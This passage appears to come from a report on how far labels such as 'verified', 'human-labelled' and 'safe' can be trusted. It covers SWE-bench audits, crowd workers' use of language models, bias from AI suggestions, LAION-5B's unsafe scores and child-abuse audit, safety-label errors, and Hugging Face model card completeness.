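OpenAI could stop using the two benchmarks, but it couldn't remove the word "verified" from either, and the first is still called SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now tags it "Flawed" but still gives the old estimate of 5–10%. Epoch AI runs only 484 of the 500 tasks because the other 16 don't work reliably on its computers, and some AI companies have left out tasks for similar reasons. Two scores on "SWE-bench Verified" may therefore come from slightly different sets of tasks.

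Scale AI does not appear to have replied publicly to the July audit. In late October 2026, Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* leaderboard page still listed human verification of the tests among the benchmark's safeguards and did not mention OpenAI's findings.

Rivalry is a poor explanation for the audit. Fortune's *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal* (2025) reported that Meta, an OpenAI competitor, had bought 49% of Scale AI and that OpenAI was ending its work with the firm. But OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro months after that deal, and others have found many of the same kinds of faults.

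Several groups have since tried to repair the benchmark. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* keeps 642 of the 731 public tasks, having repaired or removed 480 (66%). Some of the repairs fixed lesser faults, so 66% is not an estimate of how many tasks were unusable. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* describes another revision, "SWE-Bench Pro Verified", which collects 119 tasks that people had publicly reported as faulty and changes 102 of them, mostly because the tests were too narrow.

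These projects depend on knowing which tasks are faulty. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) points out that OpenAI published the results of both its audits without the labels for individual tasks, although it had released all the ratings in 2024. Ganhotra proposes that every leaderboard score come with an audit trail showing how people reviewed the benchmark, what they removed, which unstated requirements remain, and what the score would be on the cleaner tasks alone.

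*One to More, More to One* (2026) made a cleaner subset of SWE-bench Pro by removing only tasks with published evidence against them. The evidence came from another public audit for 112 of the 113 removed tasks and from OpenAI's audit for the other one. Because the labels are missing, anyone who wants to exclude the rest of the 200 or 249 tasks that OpenAI found broken has to identify them again.

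## "Human-labelled" and "human-verified" when annotators work with language models

"Human-labelled" implies that a person decided on the answer, so the label is false if the annotator pasted in a chatbot's answer. "Human-verified" allows a machine to propose the answer, but implies that a person examined it and would have corrected it if it were wrong. In its July audit of SWE-bench Pro, OpenAI had engineers form their own opinion of each task before they saw an automatic filter's analysis. That order matters more now that annotators can consult a language model while they work, or start from labels that a model has filled in.

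### How often crowd workers use models

For *Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk a dollar each to condense the abstracts of medical papers into about 100 words. They chose this task because it is laborious for people but easy for a chatbot. They received 46 summaries and estimated that workers had used a language model for 33% to 46% of them.

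To detect this, they trained a classifier on summaries that people had written for a 2019 study and on 320 that ChatGPT wrote from the same instructions. The classifier gives each new summary a probability of being machine-written. Of the 46 new summaries, 21 (46%) scored above 50% and 15 (33%) scored above 98%, so the published range comes from the choice of threshold. With sampling error included, the true share could plausibly be from 20% to 61%.

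The classifier was right on 99% of test examples, but the model-written ones were all unedited ChatGPT text, and real workers may use other models or rewrite the output. Keystroke records showed that workers had typed five of the summaries without pasting anything, and the classifier labelled all five as human. This is weak evidence of accuracy on human text, because a classifier that wrongly flagged 45% of human summaries would still get all five right about one time in 20.

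For *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* (2025), the same three researchers and three others gave the task to 161 workers on Prolific, a platform aimed at academic research. Three ways of combining the classifier's results all gave estimates of language model use between 33% and 35%. The classifier flagged 55% of the summaries from workers who had pasted text and 9% of those from workers who hadn't. Some of that 9% may have been retyped from a chatbot's answer, and others may be false alarms.

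The team then tried to prevent model use. They divided 720 workers into nine groups, each with a different combination of request (none, indirect or direct) and technical hurdle (none, the abstract shown as an image, or copying and pasting disabled). Estimated use was 27.6% with no request or hurdle, and 15.9% with a direct request and the abstract shown as an image. The indirect request, to summarise "in your own words", made little difference.

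Disabling pasting removes one of the best signs of model use, and workers asked directly not to use models wrote summaries that kept fewer of the abstract's key terms. Asking workers afterwards whether they used a model is also unreliable, since only 11 of the 31 with the clearest signs of model use admitted it.

Rates of language model use can differ widely between crowdwork platforms. In mid-2025, Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran the same five-minute survey about drones on Prolific and Mechanical Turk. They flagged participants as suspected model users if they copied questions and pasted in long outside text, pasted an answer to every open question, or admitted using a model. They flagged 8% of 50 participants on Prolific and 83.7% of 49 on Mechanical Turk, but could not confirm the flags. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants also had closely related internet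 addresses, so a few coordinated groups may explain much of the higher figure. When Xu and Malkin disabled pasting on Mechanical Turk, they estimated that at least 27.5% of participants still used a model, and 29.4% gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open question.

The most direct evidence suggests that model use is much rarer overall. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) matched ChatGPT histories donated by 408 Prolific workers with records of 712,930 submissions. A language model read any chats that overlapped with a task and judged whether ChatGPT had contributed to an answer. By this measure, ChatGPT contributed to 1% of submissions, with no detectable increase in more than three years. But 68% of the workers had used it at least once, and 21 of them accounted for 64% of the cases. Based on the published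 figures, even those 21 used ChatGPT on only about 6% of their submissions.

| Study | Platform and task | Period | Evidence | Estimated use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veselovsky and colleagues | Mechanical Turk, summaries | June 2023 | text classifier | 33–46% of summaries |
| *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* | Prolific, summaries | mid-2023 | text classifier | about 35% of summaries |
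| Xu and Malkin | Prolific, survey | mid-2025 | pasting and self-reports | 8% of participants |
| Xu and Malkin | Mechanical Turk, survey | mid-2025 | pasting and self-reports | 83.7% of participants |
| Sehgal and colleagues | Prolific, all kinds of task | 2022–2026 | donated chat histories | 1% of submissions |

The 1% estimate could be too high or too low. All 408 workers used ChatGPT at least weekly, which probably raises it. But three-quarters also used other chatbots, whose histories the researchers didn't have, and people with something to hide may have been less willing to donate their ChatGPT histories.

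The 1% is consistent with the earlier 35%, because it averages over more than 127,000 studies, most of which presumably give workers less reason to use a language model than summarising medical abstracts does. For a dataset of written summaries, the 35% is the more relevant figure, even though it dates from 2023. For a typical study on Prolific, "human-labelled" is probably true of nearly all the answers.

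Little happens when a claim that data is "human-labelled" is false. Sehgal and colleagues found 60 AI-assisted submissions that broke a clear ban on AI and had reached a payment decision. Researchers had paid for all 60. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed researchers who collect written answers from crowd workers. Of 100 respondents who had collected such answers, 44 had noticed model use in their data. Most of the 44 removed the suspect answers, but six kept at least some with no special treatment. The respondents volunteered, so these shares may not hold for the whole field.

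Of the 44 researchers, 28 took unusually fast completion as a sign of model use. That signal is doubtful, because Xu and Malkin found that the participants they suspected of using models tended to take longer than the others, though the difference could be due to chance.

### Detecting copied multiple-choice answers

About half of the assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues found involved choices, ratings or other fixed-format answers. Most dataset labels take this form. A text classifier can't detect assistance with these answers, because a "toxic" label copied from a chatbot looks the same as one the worker thought about. Prolific's detector covers only open-ended questions.

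Peer prediction is a family of methods for scoring people's answers without knowing the correct ones, by seeing how well each person's answers predict other people's. Ordinary peer prediction fails if several workers copy the same chatbot, because they will agree with one another very well. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, adapted it to give credit only for agreement that a model can't explain:

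1. The person running the study has a language model answer the questions too, and groups the questions by the model's answer.
2. Within each group, a program measures how often a worker agrees with a colleague about the same question.
3. It then subtracts how often the worker's answer to one question matches the colleague's answer to a different question in the group.

Suppose the model labels 100 comments harmless. Two careful workers each label 30 of them toxic, and 20 of those are the same comments. The two workers agree on 80 comments, 20 that both label toxic and 60 that both label harmless. Their labels for different comments would match about 58% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7), so their score is 0.80 − 0.58 = 0.22. A third worker copies the model and labels all 100 harmless. The copier's labels match a careful worker's 70% of the time, whether or not the comments are the same,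 so the copier's score is 0.70 − 0.70 = 0.

The method works only if people share some judgement that the model lacks and the study's model resembles the one the cheaters use. Zhang and colleagues tested this with five models on questions about toxicity and about which of two AI answers was better. They found that, after accounting for the model's answers, people agreed with one another more than with a cheater's model, as long as the cheater and the study used the same model. A stronger assumption, that knowing one model's answers removes all correlation between cheaters, generally failed.

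The study tested how well the method catches cheaters by replacing some workers in real datasets with simulated ones who copied GPT-4, guessed at random or nearly always gave the most common answer. On the questions comparing AI answers, the method scored a randomly chosen real worker above a randomly chosen cheater 85% of the time, compared with 70% for a version of the method that ignored the language model's answers. On three toxicity-related tasks, the advantage over that version was only one or two percentage points. Some of the real workers may also have been cheating, which would make the method look worse than it is. But the method's own model was also GPT-4, and people running a real project don't know which model the cheaters use.

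The weaker assumption is enough to catch workers who copy a model or guess on some of their questions. It isn't enough to catch workers who form an opinion and then blend it with the model's answer, which is close to what annotators are often asked to do when they review a model's suggestions.

### How suggestions change the labels

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports an experiment with preregistered hypotheses in which 410 Prolific workers made more than 7,000 annotations. The main part used 200 quotes from conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination, and workers chose which of 20 themes applied to each quote. Some worked unaided, while others saw themes suggested by GPT-4 or Llama 3.1, shown as a list of tags, a list marked as coming from AI, or choices already highlighted. Five people annotated each quote, and a theme counted if at least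 three of them chose it.

The suggestions didn't save time. Unaided workers spent an average of 54 seconds on each quote, while those with suggestions spent 66 to 91. The assisted workers also had to rate the suggestions, which may account for the extra time. They felt more confident in their answers, but did no better on questions testing their understanding of the task.

The larger effect was on the labels. Unaided workers chose 40% of the themes that GPT-4 suggested, while workers who saw the suggestions chose 81% to 87%. The share of suggested themes that all five workers accepted rose from 8% to 38% when the choices were already highlighted. A dataset maker could report this rise as better agreement, although the workers had simply all seen the same suggestions.

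Schroeder and colleagues then used each set of human labels to score the models, using a measure called F1. It combines precision, the share of the model's labels that are also in the reference answers, with recall, the share of the reference labels that the model found:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a model assigns a theme to 20 quotes, and unaided annotators assign it to ten, with five in common. Precision is 5/20, recall is 5/10 and F1 is 0.33. If annotators see the model's suggestions and accept ten more of them, the reference answers include 20 quotes, 15 of which match the model's. Precision, recall and F1 all rise to 0.75, although the model's answers haven't changed.

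In the experiment, GPT-4's average F1, weighted across answers, was 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against the labels it had influenced. For the theme "Health Education & Support", it rose from 0.20 to 0.76. Anyone who tested GPT-4 only on the labels it had influenced would conclude that it did the task well, even though it often disagreed with people who labelled without its help.

The experiment doesn't show that the assisted labels were worse. The themes are subjective, unaided workers often disagreed with one another, and a suggestion may remind a worker of a theme they had overlooked. But seeing suggestions could change what a researcher concludes about the conversations. Unaided workers found four quotes in which people based their vaccine decisions on data, while workers who saw GPT-4's tags found 19.

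Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, used a task with correct answers. Each of their 2,784 participants saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, each with a figure that was supposedly extracted by AI, and decided whether the figure was right. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves, so they knew which were wrong. They varied three things at random:

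- whether participants who rejected a figure had to supply the correct one
- whether the first three figures were all right or all wrong
- whether the most accurate 10% of participants would get a bonus

Only the first made a clear difference. When rejecting a figure meant more work, participants accepted more wrong figures but also rejected fewer correct ones, so accuracy barely changed, at 68% with the extra work and 66% without. People who had expressed more favourable views of AI in an earlier survey accepted more of the errors. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the suggestions and another correct the rejected ones, so that nobody can save effort by approving a label.

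### When assisted review does better

Everyone in Beck and colleagues' experiment saw suggestions, so it can't show whether people would have done better alone. Unaided crowd work can be poor, and there is good reason to expect a reviewer with a model to do better on factual questions, because the model can find a relevant detail that a tired worker would miss and the reviewer can check it against its source.

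Some indirect evidence supports this. In the Prolific summarising study, summaries that the classifier marked as machine-written kept 40% of the abstracts' key terms, and those it marked as human kept 31%. In *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025), researchers checked samples of annotations that marked passages in texts, and judged 49.5% of the models' and 45.3% of the crowd workers' correct. The model sample covered an extra task, so the result is best read as a rough tie. Both results compare models with people working alone.

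DeepFact comes closer to testing assisted review. Its specialists were far more accurate after auditing AI agents' verdicts than on their own, though seeing the claims again may have helped. In MedCalc-Bench, a model also helped physicians find wrong answers.

"Human-verified" can be a better sign of accuracy than "human-labelled" when the question has a factual answer and the reviewer knows enough to check it. It is a poor substitute when the purpose is to learn what people think. If a model has influenced someone's opinion of a joke or an insult, there is no source to check that opinion against.

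### Checks that would support "human-verified"

The simplest safeguard is to have reviewers answer before they see the model's label. In *RITE* (2026), a test of how AI shopping agents cope with faulty tools, three people judged each of 100 attempts without seeing the AI judge's verdict. The majority rated 89 attempts successful, while the AI judge passed 69. In 22 of the 24 disagreements, the majority passed an attempt that the AI judge had failed. Reviewers who saw the verdicts first might have accepted many of them, which would have made the AI judge's strictness harder to notice.

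Blind labelling takes as much work as labelling without a model, so most projects could do it only for a sample. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025) recommends comparing fully manual labels with human-verified ones to measure how far the model's suggestions have influenced reviewers. It also proposes changing some of the model's labels at random to see whether reviewers notice the errors.

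Suppose a model labels 5,000 items, and the project's managers plant 100 errors among them. Reviewers catch 60 of the planted errors and also correct 300 of the model's real mistakes. If real mistakes are as easy to catch as planted ones, the 300 are 60% of the total:

total real errors = 300 / 0.60 = 500

errors left = 500 − 300 = 200

About 4% of the 5,000 labels are therefore still wrong after review. The managers also have to correct the 40 planted errors that nobody caught. With only 100 planted errors, the true catch rate could be from about 50% to 70%, so roughly 130 to 300 real errors could remain.

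The assumption that planted and real errors are equally easy to catch matters far more. Beck and colleagues' participants caught 82% of figures with wrong digits and about 77% of those from the wrong year or emissions category, but only 31% of errors that required an understanding of the annotation rules. If the planted errors were all wrong digits and the real ones all required an understanding of the rules, the same calculation would estimate that about 66 errors remained when there were about 670.

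Realistic errors are difficult to make. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) planted 100 errors in research papers to test AI reviewers, but the first set was so basic that the models found the errors too easily. Harder errors required deleting important information as well as inserting mistakes. For labels, a better source might be the model's own mistakes on items whose answers experts have settled. Planted errors also don't measure how often reviewers change a correct label to a wrong one, so the test needs some known correct labels too.

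A log of changes would make the results easier to interpret. For each item, it could record the model's suggestion, any answer the reviewer gave before seeing it, the final label and who approved it. If reviewers changed only 1% of the labels, the model may have been very accurate, or they may have approved everything without looking. The share of planted errors that reviewers catch helps distinguish the two. For studies that let workers use models, Velutharambath and colleagues recommend asking workers to disclose that use and considering whether to log their interactions, so that researchers can compare answers given with different amounts of assistance.

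With these records, a publisher could label a batch "human-verified" only if the reviewers caught enough of the planted errors, and otherwise send it back for another review.

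## "Safe" scores and labels in training data: LAION-5B and safety preference sets

The largest training sets are too big for people to review, so their makers often have a program estimate which items are unsafe. One example is LAION-5B, a list of 5.85 billion links to images on the web, which the German nonprofit LAION released in March 2022. Developers used parts of it to train the image generator Stable Diffusion.

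Each entry has a link to an image, a caption, the image's dimensions and several scores, but not the image itself. One score, `punsafe`, runs from 0 to 1. The release announcement, *LAION-5B* (Beaumont, 2022), defines it as the "probability of being an unsafe image". LAION calculated it with CLIP, an OpenAI model that turns an image into a list of numbers called an embedding. Similar images get similar embeddings. A second model, trained on labelled examples, converts the embedding into the score.

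"Unsafe" here means pornographic or sexualised. The research paper on the dataset, also called *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022), describes the program as a classifier for such content, and a separate tool looked for other disturbing images. The score also doesn't cover captions. *Into the LAIONs Den* (2023) reports that hateful captions remained in a sample of the English data after every image that scored 0.5 or more was removed.

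### What LAION removed and what it left to users

LAION tried to remove only illegal content. According to Beaumont, it used embeddings to filter this out "to the possible extent". For details, LAION (2023) later referred to the announcement of an earlier, smaller dataset, *LAION-400-MILLION OPEN DATASET* (Schuhmann, 2021). That dataset's filter first tagged each image as "NSFW" (not safe for work), "UNSURE" or "UNLIKELY". It then dropped images tagged "NSFW" or "UNSURE" if the caption or the image seemed to involve children. An unsafe image wrongly tagged "UNLIKELY" would apparently have skipped the check for children.

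LAION checked 3,456 entries of the earlier dataset by hand. The tags had caught four unsafe images, missed eight and wrongly flagged 73 harmless ones. They were right 97.7% of the time, but only because nearly all the images were harmless. Schuhmann considered unsafe images rare enough "to make this not an issue". At the same rate, the tags would miss about a million unsafe images in the full dataset of 413 million, though a count of eight gives only a rough estimate.

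The newer classifier behind `punsafe` was 96.1% accurate on 3,000 hand-labelled images. Half of those images were unsafe, but only about 3% of LAION-5B scored above 0.5. The classifier could reach 96.1% on the test set by catching 93.2% of unsafe images and wrongly flagging 1% of the others. At those rates, if it flagged 3% of LAION-5B, about a third of the flagged images would be harmless, and nearly nine million unsafe images would score below 0.5.

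Schuhmann and colleagues explain that LAION tagged potentially offensive images instead of removing them, to encourage research on dataset curation and let users decide what to include. They recommended the dataset only for academic research and advised against relying on the tags to create a "truly safe" subset. Beaumont also warned that harmful content might remain after filtering, but wrote elsewhere in the announcement that the tags removed "almost all the unsafe results" from LAION's search tool.

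### The Stanford audit and the revision

In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory published an audit of the dataset, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*. 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed* (2023) reported that the audit found 3,226 suspected instances of child sexual abuse material (CSAM) and that outside experts validated 1,008 of them.

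The researchers sent links to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that compares an image's fingerprint with those of known abuse images. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection reviewed the matches, and the researchers did not look at the images themselves. Unlike digests, PhotoDNA's perceptual fingerprints are meant to stay similar when somebody resizes or slightly alters an image.

LAION withdrew the dataset and published a revised version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024. *Releasing Re-LAION-5B* (LAION, 2024) describes the procedure. The Canadian centre and Britain's Internet Watch Foundation supplied about 16.2 million digests of known images and links, and Thiel supplied another 3,114. LAION compared them with digests it had computed for its own entries in early 2023 and removed 2,236 entries without having to open any suspect links.

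LAION then used `punsafe` to make two versions:

| Version | Further items removed | Share of the original removed |
|---|---|---|
| Re-LAION-5B-research | score above 0.95 and suspicious keywords | 1.1% (65 million) |
| Re-LAION-5B-research-safe | any score above 0.45 | 3.0% (176 million) |

### The flag that did not decide anything

LAION chose 0.95 because the "overwhelming majority" of the matches had scores above 0.99. It says the lowest score among them was 0.95, although its own chronology mentions 92 items from Thiel that scored below that. Either way, most of the abuse images that the audits identified already had a very high unsafe score, but a high score did not remove an entry from the dataset. Removing every entry that scored above 0.5 would have cut the dataset by about 3% and excluded nearly all of these images.

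This pattern could partly result from how Stanford searched. In an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, Thiel said that the team began with the images LAION's classifier had rated most unsafe. That search would mostly find images with high scores. The team then looked for images similar to the confirmed ones. This was not an independent test, because the second search used embeddings of the same kind as those behind `punsafe`, so similar images would tend to have similar scores.

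The digest comparisons are better evidence because they did not depend on the score. Thiel's list accounts for 1,714 of LAION's 2,236 matched links, so at least 522 came only from the other two organisations. LAION does not report their scores separately, but if many had been low, the "overwhelming majority" of all matches could not have been above 0.99. Stanford's method therefore probably exaggerated the pattern but did not create it. Images that no organisation has on file may score differently.

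Users decided whether to filter LAION-5B, so its unsafe scores kept images out of training only if users applied them. Thiel told Hendrix that the first Stable Diffusion models were trained on a broad selection of the data, including images with high unsafe scores. A Stability AI spokesperson told 404 Media that the company had trained its models on a filtered subset and that another company, RunwayML, had released Stable Diffusion 1.5.

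### LAION's replies

LAION points out that the 1,008 validated links were 0.000017% of the dataset, or about one in 5.8 million. It calls 2,236 an upper bound on the links to material known to its partners, since many are probably dead. It argues that this bound refutes claims of many thousands.

The small share helps explain why ordinary spot checks would have missed the problem. It is less relevant to the harm, because each abuse image has a real victim and possessing even one can be a crime. The upper bound is also weaker than it sounds, because a digest comparison misses resized copies of known images and no list can include unknown ones. Thiel found that about 30% of the links the team checked were already offline, but developers may have downloaded those images before the links died and used them to train models. Thiel's "gut feeling" was that the true total could be two to five times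 what the team found.

LAION also complained about late notice. It learned of the findings from Bloomberg one day before publication, although Stanford had started the work in about September. The complaint seems reasonable, because earlier notice would have let LAION take the dataset down sooner, but LAION already knew of the general risk. In a 2021 chat message quoted by 404 Media, LAION's lead engineer, Richard Vencu, wrote that the team had tried to remove illegal material but that there was "no guarantee all of them are out".

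Thiel and LAION agree that the main remedy is to check images against child-safety organisations' lists of known abuse images. Thiel said that LAION could have filtered out all known abuse images while building the dataset if it had worked with such an organisation. LAION now recommends that anyone collecting images from the web obtain these lists, because automated filters alone are not reliable enough.

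### "Free of known links" and "safe"

LAION describes both new versions as free of links to suspected abuse material known to its partners as of July 2024. Because the claim specifies whose lists LAION used and when, an organisation with access to those lists could check it by repeating the comparison, and a single match would prove it wrong. Few outsiders can do this, because access is restricted. The claim also doesn't cover material identified after July 2024, so the dataset could still link to an image that a child-protection body identified that August.

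The absence of a match in this comparison doesn't rule out other harmful content, such as unknown abuse images, intimate images shared without consent or ordinary pornography. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024), an audit of another large image dataset, makes the same point about such comparisons.

"Safe" can't be checked this way because it doesn't specify a standard. LAION chose the 0.45 threshold for Re-LAION-5B-research-safe by looking at earlier snapshots of the data, and claims only that this removes most explicit images. In the 2022 announcement, images scoring above 0.5 counted as unsafe, while *Haste Makes Waste?* (2026), on faster image generators, keeps only images below 0.2. An image that scores 0.3 therefore meets the threshold for Re-LAION-5B-research-safe but not the one for that project.

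Later projects can also treat the "safe" label as more authoritative than LAION did. *MONET* (2026), which describes a new image dataset, calls the safe version of Re-LAION "vetted" and reports using it to exclude 1.29 million images. The dataset's makers evidently did not rely on the label alone, since they then ran three other detectors on the whole collection, which included images from other sources, and removed another 1.19 million. Some of those were probably false alarms, because a flag from any one detector was enough to remove an image.

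Filtering a dataset by safety score is an improvement, but it enforces only the score threshold. *DataComp* (2023) retrained LAION's classifier, raising its accuracy from 96.1% to 97.4%, and used it to filter images. *Who's in and who's out?* still found 400,000 entries in the filtered dataset from websites that the internet company Cloudflare classifies as not safe for work. Some of these images may be harmless, but checking the web addresses would have found them without anyone opening an image.

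LAION cannot recall old copies of its dataset. It urged everyone who still had one to switch to the new version or use it to clean their old copy, but doing so is voluntary.

### Labels that teach chatbots to be harmless

Developers also train chatbots on conversations labelled "safe" or "unsafe", or on pairs of replies in which somebody has marked the less harmful one. If an unsafe reply is labelled "safe", the model may learn to imitate it.

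Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility*, audited 11 datasets built from well-known collections, including Jigsaw's Civil Comments (a set of online comments), Anthropic's Harmless and Red Team data, and Peking University's BeaverTails and SafeRLHF. Like confident learning, their framework estimates how reliable the labels are and picks out likely errors. They found and fixed errors in 6.16% of the labels on average, and report that the corrections markedly improved models trained on the data.

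That is close to the 6% median that text dataset creators report for their own labels, so safety labels do not seem unusually accurate. But the two figures come from different methods, and an average across 11 datasets may be far from the rate in any one of them.

An overall error rate also doesn't show how many "safe" labels are wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 of 10,000 conversations are unsafe and 6% of all labels are wrong:

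| | Errors spread evenly | All errors are unsafe conversations labelled "safe" |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe conversations labelled "safe" | 60 | 600 |
| Safe conversations labelled "unsafe" | 540 | 0 |
| Share of "safe" labels that are wrong | 0.7% | 6.3% |

In the first case, more than a third of the conversations labelled "unsafe" are safe, which could teach a model to refuse harmless requests. In the second, the model trains on ten times as many harmful examples labelled as good. Audits of safety data would be more useful if they reported the two kinds of error separately.

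A later audit, *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues, 2024), focuses on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset. Chehbouni and colleagues examined its contents by hand and with automated tools, and ran experiments on how it affects models. They did the audit because developers widely use this kind of human feedback even though its quality and how well it makes models safer remain unclear.

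Some disagreements about these labels come from different standards rather than mistakes. *An Efficient and Modular Framework for Targeted Harm Mitigation in LLMS* (2026) relabelled BeaverTails, SafeRLHF and HarmfulQA because its criteria for harm differed from those behind the existing labels. A "safe" label can therefore be correct under the dataset's instructions but wrong for a developer with a stricter policy.

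A preference label is weaker still, because it only compares two replies. SafeRLHF has two replies for each prompt, and the researchers had to discard the prompts where both had the same safety label. When both replies are unsafe, the preferred one is only less harmful, so a developer who treats every preferred reply as safe will train the model on some harmful ones.

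## Datasheets, model cards and licence tags on Hugging Face

A developer who downloads a safety dataset can find out what "safe" or "preferred" means in it only if somebody wrote that down. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets for this purpose in *Datasheets for Datasets* (2021). A datasheet explains why the makers created the dataset, what it contains, how they collected and labelled it, what its intended uses are, and how they will distribute and maintain it.

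*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), by Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, proposed the model card, which does the same job for models. It covers a model's training, test results, uses and limits, as well as its developer, version, licence and any ethical considerations. Developers are also meant to report test results separately for each factor that might affect performance, such as the group a person belongs to, and for combinations of factors.

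On Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models and datasets, a model's card is its README file. A block at the top holds tags that programs can read, such as the licence and the names of the training datasets, and the rest is free text. The developer writes both. If the developer writes that a model "was tested for bias", the card looks the same whether or not anyone ran the test.

A developer can therefore fill in a field with an entry that is untrue. Most research has examined whether developers fill in the fields, because counting entries is much easier than checking them.

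### How much the documents contain

Many dataset makers do not provide a datasheet. *A Systematic Review of NeurIPS Dataset Management Practices* (Wu, Ajmani and colleagues, 2024) examined 238 dataset papers from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. It found datasheets for 48% of the papers in 2021, 62% in 2022 and 53% in 2023. The true figures may be higher, because the review covered only the material submitted with each paper.

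In an early large study of model cards, Liang and colleagues analysed 32,111 cards from Hugging Face in 2024. According to the summary of that study in *ES-Trace* (Xu, Wang and Tan, 2026), the sections developers completed least often included environmental impact, limitations and evaluation.

In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) found model cards for 498 of the 500 most-downloaded models in January 2026, and safety-specific fields for 75.2%. Their analysis relied on safety-related keywords, so vague statements could count as safety documentation. Many safety sections only warned that the model "may generate harmful content", without describing any tests or observed failures. More popular models did not have fuller safety documentation than less popular ones.

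Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, graded 100 Hugging Face cards on 11 topics, marking each topic as detailed, merely mentioned or absent. More than 90% of the cards covered the model's architecture, computing requirements and evaluation metrics. About 65% covered safety evaluation and 60% covered bias, often superficially. The cards also used 947 different section names, including 97 for usage information.

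Mamirov and colleagues then had three language models grade the public documentation of 50 models, including the long system cards that leading AI companies publish. This cost less than $3 in total. Several large companies scored about 80%, and smaller providers scored between 40% and 65%. The grades measure how complete and specific the documentation is, so a detailed but false account of a safety test would earn full marks.

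### Fields that a program reports as empty

An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable list of what went into a model and what its developer has disclosed about it. Software companies keep similar lists of the components in their products. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, produced one for each of 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads. They used a free generator from OWASP, a nonprofit that works on software security. Some of the results were:

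| Field | Models with an entry |
|---|---|
| Licence | 73.1% |
| Datasets | 39.4% |
| Technical limitations | 16.7% |
| Safety risk assessment | 9.8% |
| Energy consumption | 0.02% (19 models) |
| Intended use | 0% |
| Ethical considerations | 0% |
| Metrics | 0% |

The zeros can't describe the cards accurately. Mamirov and colleagues found evaluation metrics in more than 90% of their sample. Xu and colleagues cite a study of 61,665 model cards, 16.8% of which had an ethics section. At that rate, about 16,000 of the 97,940 models would have one.

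This is probably because the generator doesn't look for these sections or doesn't recognise them. It is hard for a program to sort free text into fixed fields when developers have 97 names for the same kind of section. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the generator's extraction logic may affect which fields appear. They inspected 100 records by hand to confirm that they had recorded the generator's scores correctly, but this didn't test whether the generator had read the cards correctly. The 9.8% for safety risk assessment may therefore also be too low.

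The generator can also make documentation look better than it is. It filled the description field for 99.99% of the models, but only 211 of those descriptions contained more than placeholder text. Every model also got all 20 of the 100 points given for a group of required fields, which includes the bill of materials' own serial number and format. This helps explain why no model scored below 46.6, compared with an average of 54.3.

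Sometimes the missing information is in another document. For OLMo 2, an open model from the research institute Ai2, the OWASP generator found the link to the technical paper but reported the energy use as missing, although the paper gives it as 131 megawatt-hours. Xu and colleagues audited 26 models that can write code, using a language model to rate how much evidence their documents disclosed on 20 ethical topics. The average score was 1.77 out of 5 for the model cards alone and 2.82 with linked documents included. Even then, most of the models' documents had no evidence on topics such as fair wages and working conditions.

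A linked paper may describe a different version of the model. Xu and colleagues found several such mismatches, so an auditor who follows a link still has to confirm which model the evidence is about.

### Cards written by language models

Language models could fill in many of the empty fields cheaply. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (Toma, Grewal and Bezemer, 2026) tested whether a language model could write the cards for 48 popular models from the papers, configuration files and other material in their repositories.

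Two other language models then compared each section with the files it cited, and a third settled their disagreements. The models found no errors in 26 of the 48 cards (54%). The other 22 cards had an average of 1.4 incorrect sections, or about 2% of all the sections in the study. Toma and colleagues did not confirm the reported errors by hand, and the models may have missed others.

In about 60% of the reported errors, the card misstated its source, for example by giving the wrong dataset size. Another 23% were guesses the source did not support. In one card, the language model inferred a model's language specialisation from its name. Some of the remaining errors came from contradictions in the files. The configuration file for BLOOM, an open language model, gives its vocabulary as 250,880 items, while the paper gives 250,680.

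The generated cards filled in some sections that the original authors had usually left out. For example, 75% of the original cards gave no information on how the developers had prepared the test data, compared with 42% of the generated ones. Some of the new entries probably came from the papers, but a model that sometimes guesses can make a card less reliable while making it more complete.

Toma and colleagues saw a similar problem when they asked a language model only to rearrange existing cards under standard headings. People had to correct unsupported or misread content in 147 of 1,440 sections (10%). Most of these corrections were in descriptive or subjective sections, such as intended users and ethical considerations, which a reader would rely on for safety information.

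A card that matches its sources perfectly may still be wrong, because the developer usually wrote the sources too. The judges could confirm that a card reported a test result correctly, but not that the test took place.

### Do licence tags match the authors' terms?

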